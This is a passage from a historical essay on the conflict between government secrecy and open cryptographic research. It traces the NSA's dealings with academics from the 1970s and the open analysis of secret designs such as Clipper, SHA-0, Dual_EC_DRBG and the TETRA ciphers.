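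IBM's unpublished design rules did not protect other designers' ciphers. The Japanese telephone company NTT published its cipher FEAL in the late 1980s. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke the four-round version by comparing the encryptions of related messages, and in 1990 Murphy broke it with only 20 chosen messages. If IBM had published its rules in 1975, NTT's designers could have checked FEAL against them before anyone used it. IBM and the NSA had kept the rules secret because designers of foreign military ciphers could have used them too.

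## The dispute over restricting publication, from 1970

The 1970 Defense Science Board task force, whose members included Edward Teller, thought classified information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years. The task force found it more reasonable to assume that others would learn it within about one year, through spying, independent discovery or other means. It suspected that the United States might gain more than it lost by giving up secrecy altogether, but did not think this was practical.

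The task force's estimate was an expert judgement, and the known cases vary too much for a single figure. Soviet spies passed on the design of the plutonium bomb before anyone had tested it. GCHQ's lead on public-key cryptography lasted between three and six years, and differential cryptanalysis stayed out of the open literature for about sixteen years. Cryptographers also needed their secrets to last unusually long. Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that some American cipher equipment then in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was working on systems meant to last until 2030. If the task force was right, the secrets behind such equipment would be known to outsiders for most of the time it was in use.

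### The Meyer letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that had published Martin Hellman's papers. Meyer, a member, warned that publishing articles on cryptography might break the rules on exporting arms. He gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own.

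Hellman's group was due to present new work at an IEEE symposium that October, so Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer for advice. In a memo described by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), he accepted that secrecy had served the Allies well in the Second World War, but argued that businesses now needed encryption for their computers and that weak commercial encryption was itself a threat to national security. He had tried to stay out of the NSA's way, but its staff would not tell him which topics to avoid. The lawyer thought publication was legal, but warned Hellman that if a court found him guilty, Stanford could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. At the symposium, Hellman presented papers for two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, while they stood on the stage. The government took no action.

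The next year the Patent Office imposed two secrecy orders at the NSA's request. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. Under one order, he could get two years in prison and a $10,000 fine for describing it to anyone except federal agents. The other stopped a group of inventors in Seattle from marketing a cheap voice scrambler. Both cases caused an outcry, and officials lifted the orders within months.

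Admiral Bobby Inman, who became NSA director the month Meyer wrote his letter, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error. Middle managers had requested it even though the material had already appeared in the open literature. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) quotes Inman as saying he approved the scrambler order himself because his reviewers disagreed and he preferred to "err on the side of national security". He then required a board of senior staff to approve any new order. By 1980 the NSA had only seven orders in force, six of them on cipher inventions from the 1930s. The task force's five-year limit was far too short for those inventions if nobody else had discovered them, but the NSA could not be sure that nobody had.

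### Inman's appeal and voluntary review

In October 1978 Inman gave the first press interview by any NSA director and asked academics for a "dialogue". The agency feared that foreign governments might learn from published research that their ciphers were weak and replace them, and that someone might publish methods close to those that protected American messages. Inman wanted legal powers like those in the Atomic Energy Act, but his proposed bill was "dead on arrival", according to an internal NSA history.

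The agency also tried to influence which research the government paid for. In April 1977 two NSA officials told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over cryptographic work. The foundation had already checked and found no such directive, and the House Committee on Government Operations later found no law or policy that supported the claim. In 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA. The NSA had decided that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and it offered to discuss NSA funding for the work.

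Adleman refused because he feared that the NSA would classify his research. The NSF funded him that December on the condition that he show it any potentially classifiable results and wait up to 60 days before publishing them. MIT objected to this wording and negotiated a different version for Rivest. MIT already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

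The NSA probably could not have picked out the most important research in advance. It had approved an earlier NSF proposal from Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA. According to the agency's internal history, the proposal was so general that the NSA "did not spot the threat". After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, about 7,000 people wrote to the inventors for a copy of their technical report.

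In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member group, including the NSA's general counsel, to find a compromise. The group considered requiring researchers to submit every cryptography paper to the agency, but rejected this partly because its members had no clearances and could not tell how much secrecy was needed. In 1981 it proposed voluntary prepublication review, in which authors would send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would give reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and journals did not have to take part or accept the result. Davida, a member of the group, voted against the plan because he thought a voluntary system might become compulsory.

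By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under this procedure and decided that two had implications for national security. Wallerstein writes that it resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction, but he doesn't say whether the authors changed anything. If they did, security concerns altered about 4% of the papers. That was a light burden, but it doesn't show that the system protected much, since anyone with an alarming result could publish it without sending it to the NSA. The agency itself feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, especially as journals were considering papers while it was still reviewing them.

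The arrangement lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" because cryptography had so many new uses. It had also started under unusually easy conditions, when a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, published fewer than 100 papers a year.

Inman's predictions proved less accurate than Hellman's. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign users had adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had expected, so the damage to intelligence was smaller than he had feared. By then he was as worried about companies' computers as Hellman had been in the 1970s. He said that if he had the decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make good encryption available. Only the NSA knows how much foreign traffic it lost, but Inman had little reason to understate the danger he had warned about. Hellman said he regretted listening to his ego in the heat of the dispute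 instead of working out what was right.

The NSA kept more influence over the ciphers people used than over what researchers published. According to its internal history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the DES key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so trying them all takes 256 times as long with 56 bits as with 48, and 256 times as long again with 64. In 1979 Inman publicly called the charge that the NSA had weakened DES "totally false". Academics could see that the key was short, but they could not see that the agency had asked for an even shorter one.

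### The view inside the NSA

David Boak, one of the two officials who visited the NSF in 1977, also lectured to new NSA staff. In *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, Boak (1981) frankly describes how the agency saw the dispute. An appeals panel declassified the text in October 2015.

In private the NSA had much the same fears that Inman expressed in public, so he was probably sincere. Boak thought the main danger was that first-class American mathematicians would teach foreign governments to protect their messages. He thought they were less likely to find ways to attack American ciphers. He also warned his staff against thinking only of the Soviet Union, whose cryptography was already sophisticated, because information of little use to the Soviets could be extremely valuable to other countries.

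Boak also argued that secrecy can protect a cipher from its designers' mistakes. The NSA had shown only that its ciphers resisted attacks its own people could think of. An enemy had to discover how a cipher worked before attacking it properly, and might then need years to assemble the people and equipment. If the NSA ever introduced a major system with complete surprise, he wrote, it might be safe for some years even with a fatal flaw that nobody had noticed. This is a good argument for hiding a design that will be used for a short time. It is weaker for one that will be used for decades, because the enemy has much longer to find the flaw and secrecy keeps away friendly outsiders who might have found it first.

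Boak also criticized his own side. He said that people who wanted to classify things were quite capable of claiming "irreparable harm" where there was little or none, and cited the agency's past insistence on patent secrecy for trivial devices. He admitted that the NSA had "no monopoly on brains". He thought that the work of academics and companies might benefit the government enough to make up for the loss of security, since most military voice communications were still unprotected and a cheap commercial device would be better than nothing.

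Boak had mixed views on public-key cryptography. He complained that the keys were long, that senders could not decrypt their own messages to check them, and that an impostor could take over a conversation. The NSA was therefore "not yet prepared to accept PKC as a wave of the future". The released text does not mention digital signatures, which academics had proposed five years earlier and which help with the impostor problem. But Boak saw that the method might be useful for sending people the keys to ordinary ciphers. This became one of its main uses, though he imagined only small groups of users. He was writing a non-technical introduction, and the agency's mathematicians may have been better informed.

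### The Corson report and NSDD-189

In 1982 a National Academies panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, considered whether American universities were helping the Soviet military. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), concluded that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology on a damaging scale. But the panel saw no documented case of open scientific communication directly causing a critical loss. The serious losses came mostly through equipment purchases, spying and illegal trade.

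The panel gave two explanations for this. First, published results rarely have a direct military use without practical know-how, which people learn by working with those who have it. Second, the Soviet scientists best able to understand American papers could not easily pass the ideas on, because Soviet military research was so secretive and compartmentalized. Both explanations are plausible, but if a published idea did help a foreign weapons designer, there might be no evidence of it.

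The panel recommended "security by accomplishment", meaning staying ahead through better research. Its main example was the transistor. American researchers shared their knowledge of it freely in the early 1950s, and the United States came to lead the world in electronics. The example has the weakness already noted for fields opened after the war, since nobody knows how the transistor industry would have done if the research had been kept secret.

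The panel wanted no restrictions on university research unless a technology met all four of these conditions:

- It was developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application.
- It had identifiable direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military advantage from it in the near term.
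- The United States was the only source, or any other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Even then, the government would not always need to classify the work. It could instead bar certain foreign nationals from a project it funded and take 60 days to comment on manuscripts, but it could not order changes.

President Reagan adopted a simpler rule in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It states that the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that if national security requires control, the government should classify the work. Apart from restrictions in existing statutes, this left no middle category of unclassified but controlled research. The directive does not cover research that a company keeps secret for commercial reasons. National security adviser Condoleezza Rice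 reaffirmed it in 2001, and JASON urged the government to do so again in 2019. The directive remained official policy into the 2020s, alongside newer rules on researchers' foreign funding and affiliations.

### Kantrowitz's case for openness

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz went further than the Corson panel. He had helped to work out how missile warheads could survive re-entering the atmosphere, and his laboratory built some of the most powerful lasers of the time, according to Reason's *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*. In an essay called *The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz (1989) argued that secrecy weakens a country's military technology in the long run. His argument has four premises:

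1. Large technical advances depend on trying unexpected ideas and eliminating errors.
2. Secrecy hinders both, because people with a new idea or a criticism cannot seek support outside their own hierarchy.
3. Secrecy lets officials hide waste and mistakes, and others copy them when they see that it works and is safe.
4. This corruption takes time to spread, so secrecy can help in a short emergency but does more harm the longer it lasts.

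He concluded that in a long peacetime rivalry the more open society will develop better technology. He accepted that some things, such as submarine positions, should stay secret.

Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics can attack a cherished error in journals and at meetings. In a secret project, he thought, the side with more political strength usually wins. The X-ray laser fits this description fairly well. Livermore's scientists revised their faulty measurements within weeks of a briefing, but Roy Woodruff could not send his letters correcting Teller's claims.

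Inman worried that a handful of academics would reveal things that other countries' secret agencies had missed. Kantrowitz asked why, if open researchers could do that, they could not also find what the NSA had missed. He proposed that the government fund open research programmes alongside secret ones, with no exchange of secrets between them. In cryptography, he argued, the open programmes would give early warning of how an enemy might break American codes.

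Boak's lectures suggest a partial answer. The NSA worried mainly about countries whose cryptographers were much weaker than its own, and academics could teach those countries a great deal without discovering anything new to the NSA. But Kantrowitz's argument holds if academics made even a few discoveries that the NSA had missed, and digital signatures may have been one.

His essay contains few historical cases, and he told Reason that he would like to know more about the history of secrecy so that he could make a better case.

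### Private companies and the NSA as counterexamples

Kantrowitz's argument does not explain why private companies develop many successful products in secret. Perhaps a badly run company suffers sooner than a badly run agency because it has competitors, or perhaps most commercial secrets end when the product goes on sale. If so, secrecy does the most damage where it takes a long time to learn whether the work was good.

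The NSA is a harder case for him. It had been secretive for decades when he wrote, with no clear public sign that its work was getting worse. Secrecy might do steady harm that an agency can reasonably accept while the benefits are larger. But nobody outside can measure the NSA's performance, and a growing budget could have hidden a decline. Its reputation may also be inflated. Claims that it was decades ahead of academics are based largely on differential cryptanalysis, where its lead was shorter and IBM's designers shared it.

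### A model of secret innovation

In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) challenge Kantrowitz's claim that secrecy stops people from trying new ideas. They use a mathematical model of a researcher and her manager to explain why secretive agencies have produced radical inventions such as reconnaissance satellites. The researcher has a risky idea that is not worth deploying untested. A pilot study would show whether it is promising but could cause a scandal. Whoever authorises a step suffers the full political damage from it, while the other suffers only a fraction.

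Let *λ* be the chance that the study goes well enough for the manager to deploy the idea, and *V* the expected value of the idea if he does. The study has a political cost *k* and deployment has a cost *c*, which for simplicity are the same for both people. In an open agency the manager has to authorise the study, and he refuses if

*λ*(*V* − *c*) < *k*

In a secret agency the researcher can run the study without telling him. She then bears its full cost, but only a fraction *x* of the cost of deployment, because the manager will authorise that. She goes ahead if

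*λ*(*V* − *xc*) > *k*

Suppose that *V* is 10, *c* is 5, *k* is 2 and *x* is 0.2. The manager will authorise the study only if its chance of success is at least 40%, but the researcher will run it if the chance is above about 22%. An idea with a 30% chance is therefore tested in the secret agency but not in the open one. If the researcher runs the study secretly, the manager's expected gain is 0.3 × (10 − 5) − 0.2 × 2 = 1.1. If he finds out and stops it, he gets nothing, so he has no reason to monitor her, even if monitoring is free.

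Joseph and Poznansky illustrate the model with CORONA, the first American spy satellite programme, and MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to master mind control. The CIA gave people drugs without their knowledge under MKULTRA, which is a warning that secrecy that protects good ideas from cautious managers will also protect abusive ideas.

The model is about secrecy within an organisation, where staff hide work from their own managers. An agency could allow this and still publish the results later, or it could let managers see everything and publish nothing. The open organisation in the model is also a government agency whose managers fear blame, whereas a university professor often needs nobody's permission to try an odd idea. The model is therefore a good reason to give researchers some privacy at the start of a project, but a much weaker reason to keep finished work from outside critics.

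### Which premises the evidence can test

The premise that secrecy hinders the correction of errors is the easiest to test, because ground truth sometimes shows who was right. The cases so far support a limited version of it. Closed communities corrected many errors when they had frequent tests or independent reviewers, and did worse when they had neither, as with the German reviews of Enigma. Historians can also look for cherished errors by comparing what insiders knew with what their superiors told the government. To show that secrecy caused any discrepancy, they would need similar records from unclassified programmes, because officials exaggerate about those too.

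There is much less evidence that the harm grows with time. Testing this properly would require a record of one institution's errors over several decades, and no such record is public. The weapons laboratories are a partial counterexample. After almost fifty years of secrecy, they strengthened their reviews when they could no longer conduct nuclear tests, so a closed community can still improve how it corrects errors after a long time.

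Kantrowitz's conclusion about rival societies is almost impossible to test, because Western countries were not only more open than the Soviet Union but also richer, and both sides did their most important weapons research in secret. The contrast in openness was sharper in cryptography, since Boak had never seen an unclassified Soviet document on the subject. He thought this gave the Soviets an advantage, because the United States had to spend fortunes to collect the kind of information it was giving away. To find out whether Boak or Kantrowitz was right, historians would need to know which ciphers each side broke, and much of that is still secret.

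Kantrowitz also observed that all rewards in academic science come through publication, while secret organisations reward people for pleasing their superiors. The NSA has tried to address this problem with JSCoRE, a classified, peer-reviewed cybersecurity journal founded because researchers doing secret work had no recognised secure venue for it. Like the earlier *Journal of Defense Research*, it can give authors some credit among their colleagues and bring more reviewers to their work. But all those reviewers need clearances, so the journal does less to correct blind spots that cleared researchers share.

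## Secret designs examined by open cryptographers, 1993 to 2023

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen in when the law allowed it. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret. To reassure the public, the President directed that respected outside experts be allowed to see the details and publish their verdict. NIST invited eleven people, who would need security clearances, and six declined. The five who accepted included Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES.

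Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, found no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack in the next 30 to 40 years by trying every key. Its keys were 80 bits long, 24 more than those of DES, and the panel assumed that the cost of computing would halve every eighteen months. Breaking Skipjack would therefore cost as much after 24 × 1.5 = 36 years as breaking DES did in 1993. The panel also found no significant risk of a shortcut attack.

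The panel depended heavily on the NSA for its finding about shortcuts. The panel met for three days in June and three in July, and admitted that a full evaluation would take many years. So it focused on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher, and learned that dozens of people had tried to break it, many for at least a year. The members also did some work of their own. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, ran statistical tests at the NSA, with suggestions from Martin Hellman, and checked the cipher's resistance to differential cryptanalysis.

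The police did not need a weakness in Skipjack to listen in. At the start of a call the chip sent a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, which contained

32 (serial number) + 80 (encrypted session key) + 16 (checksum) = 128 bits

The chip encrypted the session key, which was the key for that call, with a second key unique to the chip. It then encrypted the whole LEAF with a key that all the chips shared. An agent who had intercepted a call could remove this outer layer, read the serial number, and ask two escrow agencies for the two halves of the chip's unique key. To stop people from leaving out the LEAF, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid one. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unique key, so it could check only the checksum, not whether the LEAF contained the session key.

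Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that this gave little protection. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the NSA gave him sample cards containing a related chip and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish what he found. He did not know the cipher, the shared key or the checksum formula, so he fed the card altered LEAFs and watched which ones it accepted. The card always rejected a LEAF with a single bit changed, but a random 128-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of passing a 16-bit check.

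A user could therefore have his own chip test random strings until one passed, and send that string in place of the real LEAF. The receiving chip would accept it, Skipjack would protect the call, and an agent who decrypted the fake LEAF would get nonsense. A 32-bit checksum would have raised the number of tries to more than four billion, but the other two fields left only 16 bits for it.

NSA staff had briefed the panel on the LEAF in June 1993, and its members knew that security depended on the whole system. But the President's direction covered only the algorithm, and the government was still designing parts of the escrow system, so the panel left those for a final report. It also concentrated on whether an eavesdropper could break the cipher. Blaze asked whether a user could keep the government out, which testing Skipjack could not have shown.

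The panel argued that Skipjack should stay secret because anyone who knew the cipher could build devices that worked with legitimate ones but had no proper LEAF. Blaze later showed how to get the same result without knowing the cipher. The panel's members had clearances and expertise, so they might have found the flaw first if they had been given a wider remit and a few cards to experiment with.

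NIST replied in June 1994 that the system still met its basic design objective, according to the statement reposted in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994). AT&T argued that its Clipper telephone differed from the card because it worked in real time and gave users no access to the LEAF. Frankel and Yung later described further attacks on Clipper in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*. Blaze thinks the chip would have failed even without his attack, because it needed expensive hardware and a central database of keys that would have attracted thieves.

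### Skipjack after declassification

The government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. The next day, after several hours of work, Eli Biham, Adi Shamir and their colleagues wrote up their first observations in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* (1998). A week later, they reported in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (1998) that removing 3 of the cipher's 320 XOR operations would let a personal computer break it in seconds. They thought this showed that Skipjack lacked a large margin of safety.

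Within a year, Biham, Biryukov and Shamir had an attack on 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds, described in full in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (2005). The attack uses a difference that can never occur, whereas ordinary differential cryptanalysis looks for differences that are likely to occur. Skipjack divides its 64-bit block into four words. If two blocks differ only in the second word before round 5, their fourth words are always identical after round 16. If two blocks differ only in the first word after round 28, their fourth words must have differed after round 16. The first difference can therefore never lead to the second.

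An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages and asks which keys would make a pair follow this impossible path. Those keys must be wrong. Each useful pair rules out about 2³² of the 2⁸⁰ keys, and the attack uses 2⁴⁹ pairs, which gives 2⁸¹ eliminations. Many keys come up more than once, so the share that survives is

(1 − 2⁻⁸⁰)^(2⁸¹) ≈ *e*⁻² ≈ 0.14

where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718. The attacker then tries the remaining keys, of which there are about 2⁷⁷. Finding them takes about as much work again, so the total is 2⁷⁸, only four times faster than trying every key. The attack also needs more than two million terabytes of memory.

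The attack fails against the full 32 rounds because each pair rules out only about 2¹⁶ keys and takes at least 2³² calculations to analyse, which is slower than trying the keys one by one. The panel had therefore been right about the cipher itself, and the open analysts gave a much better idea of how close attacks came to breaking it. The NSA's designers may have calculated that margin exactly, or they may not have known about impossible differentials and been a little lucky.

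The open researchers also made mistakes. Another group published attacks on versions of Skipjack with up to 28 rounds, and in 2001 Louis Granboulan found that several of the attacks did not work. He could check them because the group had published its method.

### The change from SHA-0 to SHA-1

The NSA also designed the Secure Hash Algorithm, or SHA, which NIST adopted in May 1993. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short digest, and people usually sign the digest instead of the message. Someone who finds two messages with the same digest, called a collision, can get a signature on one and attach it to the other. SHA's digests have 160 bits, and *n* messages make about *n*²/2 pairs, so anyone can expect to find a collision by chance after hashing about 2⁸⁰ messages.

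In April 1994 NIST announced that NSA researchers had found a "minor flaw" in their own hash function while continuing to evaluate it. Neither NIST's *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994) nor its *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 180–1, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (1995) explained the flaw. In the approval notice, NIST described the repair, a one-bit rotation, and said that it improved security. Cryptographers now call the original version SHA-0 and the repaired one SHA-1.

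The rotation changes how the function expands each block of a message from sixteen 32-bit words to eighty. In SHA-0 each new word is

*W*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₋₃ ⊕ *W*ᵢ₋₈ ⊕ *W*ᵢ₋₁₄ ⊕ *W*ᵢ₋₁₆

and SHA-1 then moves every bit of the result one place to the left, with the leftmost bit going round to the other end. Without the rotation, the first bit of a new word depends only on the first bits of earlier words, the second only on the second bits, and so on. An attacker can study each of the 32 positions separately, and there are only 2¹⁶ possible patterns for a position.

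In 1998, Chabaud and Joux showed how to exploit this in *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*. If an attacker changes one bit of one word, he can cancel the effect by changing certain bits in the next five words. But the expansion fixes most of the eighty words, so he needs a pattern of changes and corrections that it can produce. They searched all the patterns for a given bit position and found 128 that met the basic conditions. The best led to a collision in about 2⁶¹ steps, roughly 500,000 times fewer than finding one by chance would take. The method was no faster than chance against SHA-1.

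Chabaud and Joux had very probably found the NSA's reason for the change, since the rotation blocks exactly this attack. The NSA was about four years ahead of them, and about three years ahead of the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang, who found the same pattern of changes in 1997. Chabaud and Joux worked at a French military electronics centre rather than a university, but the centre let them publish. A government laboratory can belong to the open field if its staff can publish.

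This is one of the best examples of a closed community correcting its own error. The NSA found a flaw that no outsider had reported, and NIST announced it within a year of adopting the standard. But nobody explained the repair, so, as with IBM's rules for DES, designers elsewhere could not learn from it, and users had to trust it. Wang and two colleagues published a theoretical attack on the repaired version, SHA-1, in 2005, and researchers in Amsterdam and at Google produced a collision in 2017.

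### Dual_EC_DRBG

The NSA's unexplained choices turned out to protect users in DES and SHA, but probably made users less secure in Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC). Dual EC is a pseudorandom number generator, which stretches a small amount of true randomness into a long supply of numbers for making keys. Anyone who can predict those numbers can usually work out the keys.

The generator uses points on an elliptic curve. There is a rule for adding two points to get a third, so it is possible to multiply a point by a whole number by adding it to itself repeatedly. This is easy to do, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to reverse it on a well-chosen curve and recover the number. Dual EC has two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, and a secret internal state *s*. If *x*( ) means the first coordinate of a point, each step works like this:

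*r* = *x*(*sP*)

output = *x*(*rQ*), without its first 16 bits

next state = *x*(*rP*)

The trapdoor is a number *e* for which *eQ* = *P*. Someone who knows *e* can take the point behind an output, *rQ*, and multiply it:

*e*(*rQ*) = *r*(*eQ*) = *rP*

The first coordinate of *rP* is the next state, which determines every later output.

The same trick works with ordinary powers, using remainders after division by 23. Let *Q* be 5 and *P* be 10. Since 5³ = 125 leaves a remainder of 10, the secret *e* is 3. If *r* is 6, the generator outputs the remainder of 5⁶, which is 8, and its next state is the remainder of 10⁶, which is 6. An attacker who knows *e* and sees the 8 can compute that next state from 8³ = 512, which also leaves a remainder of 6.

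In the real generator, the attacker also has to guess the 16 missing bits. That gives 65,536 candidates, about half of which correspond to points on the curve, and the attacker can find the right one by checking them against the next output. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft announced this possibility at a conference in August 2007. *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng* describes how they tested it by replacing *Q* with a point they had made themselves, so that they knew the secret. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the internal state.

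They were careful not to accuse anyone. A suitable *e* exists for every possible *Q*, so its existence proves nothing. A designer who picked *Q* at random would not know *e*, but one who picked a secret number and multiplied *P* by it to get *Q* could easily work out *e*. Nobody can tell from *Q* alone which method the designer used.

Some of the people writing the standard had known about the problem for years. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces an exchange from October 2004 in which John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked where *Q* came from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that summer, replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. He wrote that it could also be generated in a standard way, but "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey later said he had not seen why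 this mattered. In his notes on a draft, he had already admitted he was at the limit of his competence and asked for help from others, including "the NSA guys".

Two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom had discovered the attack by January 2005. They apparently did not report it to the American standards committee, although the company sought patents on ways to exploit and avoid the back door. According to Kelsey, Ferguson raised it with the committee that year, and the NSA answered that it had generated the points *P* and *Q* in a secure, classified way. In a December 2013 presentation, NIST acknowledged that the points had come from the NSA's designers.

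In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, in Norway, sent NIST a paper showing that Dual EC's output was measurably biased, and two researchers in the Netherlands improved his attack in May. NIST adopted Dual EC in June without removing the bias. Schneier wrote in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* that the bias was too small to make the generator unusable, but that the possible back door was a much bigger problem. NIST told him that it had no evidence that anyone had or would ever have the secret numbers, and that it was not withdrawing the algorithm.

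RSA Security, a leading supplier of encryption software, had made Dual EC the default in one of its products, though by the end of 2007 most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use a generator so slow and suspicious. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to make Dual EC the default. In September 2013 the New York Times, drawing on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. RSA Security then warned its customers to stop using the default, as *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) notes. NIST removed Dual EC from its draft guidance in 2014 and from the final version in 2015.

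Open analysis found the possible back door within about a year of the standard's adoption, but getting rid of it took another six years and a leak. As with Enigma, finding the weakness was easier than persuading the people in charge to act. The process was also less open than it looked. Kelsey said that public review of the American committee's standards was "not very public", partly because outsiders had to pay for copies.

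Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency kept *e*. But it blocked a harmless way of choosing *Q* and would not let Johnson discuss it. Together with the memos, this makes an innocent explanation hard to believe. The back door also put Americans at risk. In 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed that an intruder had altered its firewall software, and researchers found that the intruder had replaced the *Q* in Juniper's version of Dual EC with another point.

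### The TETRA radio ciphers

TETRA is a European standard for radios used by police, emergency services, armed forces, and railway and power grid operators in more than 100 countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) introduced it in 1995 with secret ciphers, which manufacturers could see only if they agreed not to disclose them. In 2023 Carlo Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels, of the Dutch security company Midnight Blue, published the first detailed open analysis. They had extracted the ciphers from a Motorola radio by breaking its protections.

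One of the ciphers, TEA1, takes an 80-bit key but reduces it to 32 bits before using it. That leaves about four billion possible keys instead of 10²⁴, and an attacker with ordinary consumer hardware can try them all in about a minute. ETSI objected to the term "back door" and said it had designed TEA1 to satisfy export controls. That distinction might not matter to buyers who believed they had 80-bit protection. Meijer and his colleagues found no similar weakness in TEA2, the version for European police forces.

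They also found a flaw that affected all the ciphers. A TETRA radio encrypts a message by combining it with a stream of bits that depends partly on the time, and it gets the time from an unauthenticated broadcast. An attacker can impersonate the network, send the radio an old time, and make it produce the same stream that protected an earlier message. Unlike the short key, this flaw does not seem to have helped anyone satisfy export rules, so it was probably unintentional. In late 2023 ETSI decided to publish the ciphers.

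TEA1 and Dual EC are weak evidence about whether closed communities do worse research, because their designers probably understood them well and gave their sponsors what they wanted. Clipper's short checksum, the flaw in SHA-0 and TETRA's handling of time are better evidence, because they look like errors the designers would have fixed if they had noticed them. The NSA itself found the flaw in SHA-0. Outsiders found the other two. Blaze reported Clipper's within about a year of its announcement, and Midnight Blue reported TETRA's after 28 years. Midnight Blue had to break into a radio first, while Blaze had a card from the NSA and permission to publish.

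Secrecy makes both accidental and deliberate weaknesses last longer. More reviewers inside a closed community may catch an honest mistake, but they cannot help users much if their employer put the weakness there on purpose and they are not allowed to discuss it.

### Flame and Soliloquy

Closed communities have also made discoveries that open researchers had not. In May 2012, security researchers reported Flame, espionage software that had infected computers mainly in Iran and other Middle Eastern countries. It could spread by posing as a Microsoft update, using a forged certificate. Its developers had forged the certificate by finding a collision in MD5, an older hash function that open researchers had already broken.

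Marc Stevens, a cryptographer in Amsterdam, analysed the certificate and concluded that Flame's makers had used a new variant of the attack. In 2007 he and two colleagues had published the first way to make two MD5 inputs collide when each begins with a different text of the attacker's choice, which is what a forger needs. Flame's makers produced the same kind of collision by a different method. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame, but neither government confirmed this. Its makers had expert cryptanalysts, but nobody knows when they found their method, so the certificate does not show that they were ahead of open researchers. They may have started from published work.

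The clearest recent case for closed research comes from GCHQ. In 2007 Dan Shepherd, one of its researchers, proposed a public-key system called Soliloquy. He and his colleagues hoped it would resist quantum computers, which could in principle break RSA and Diffie-Hellman. Soliloquy's public key describes a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and its private key is an unusually short element that generates the lattice. Many other elements also generate it, but most are far too long to be useful.

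Between 2010 and 2013, GCHQ's researchers worked out an attack on Soliloquy. A quantum computer would first find any generator, and an ordinary calculation would then shorten it to recover the private key. GCHQ abandoned the system, and in October 2014 Shepherd, Peter Campbell and Michael Groves published *Soliloquy: A Cautionary Tale*. Open cryptographers had been proposing systems with similar keys since about 2010. In the two years after the paper appeared, several groups of them analysed the shortening step rigorously and described the quantum step more fully.

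GCHQ had thus found and admitted a serious flaw in its own invention before anyone outside the agency found it. Its short paper left gaps, which open researchers filled. This was a better outcome than with public-key encryption, which GCHQ developed in the 1970s and kept secret for more than twenty years.

### AES and SIKE

By the late 1990s DES's short key had made it unsafe, so NIST held an open competition to replace it. Cryptographers from around the world submitted fifteen designs in 1998. The entrants had a strong incentive to attack one another's ciphers, and critics broke one of them, Deutsche Telekom's MAGENTA, at the conference where its designers presented it. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) the following year.

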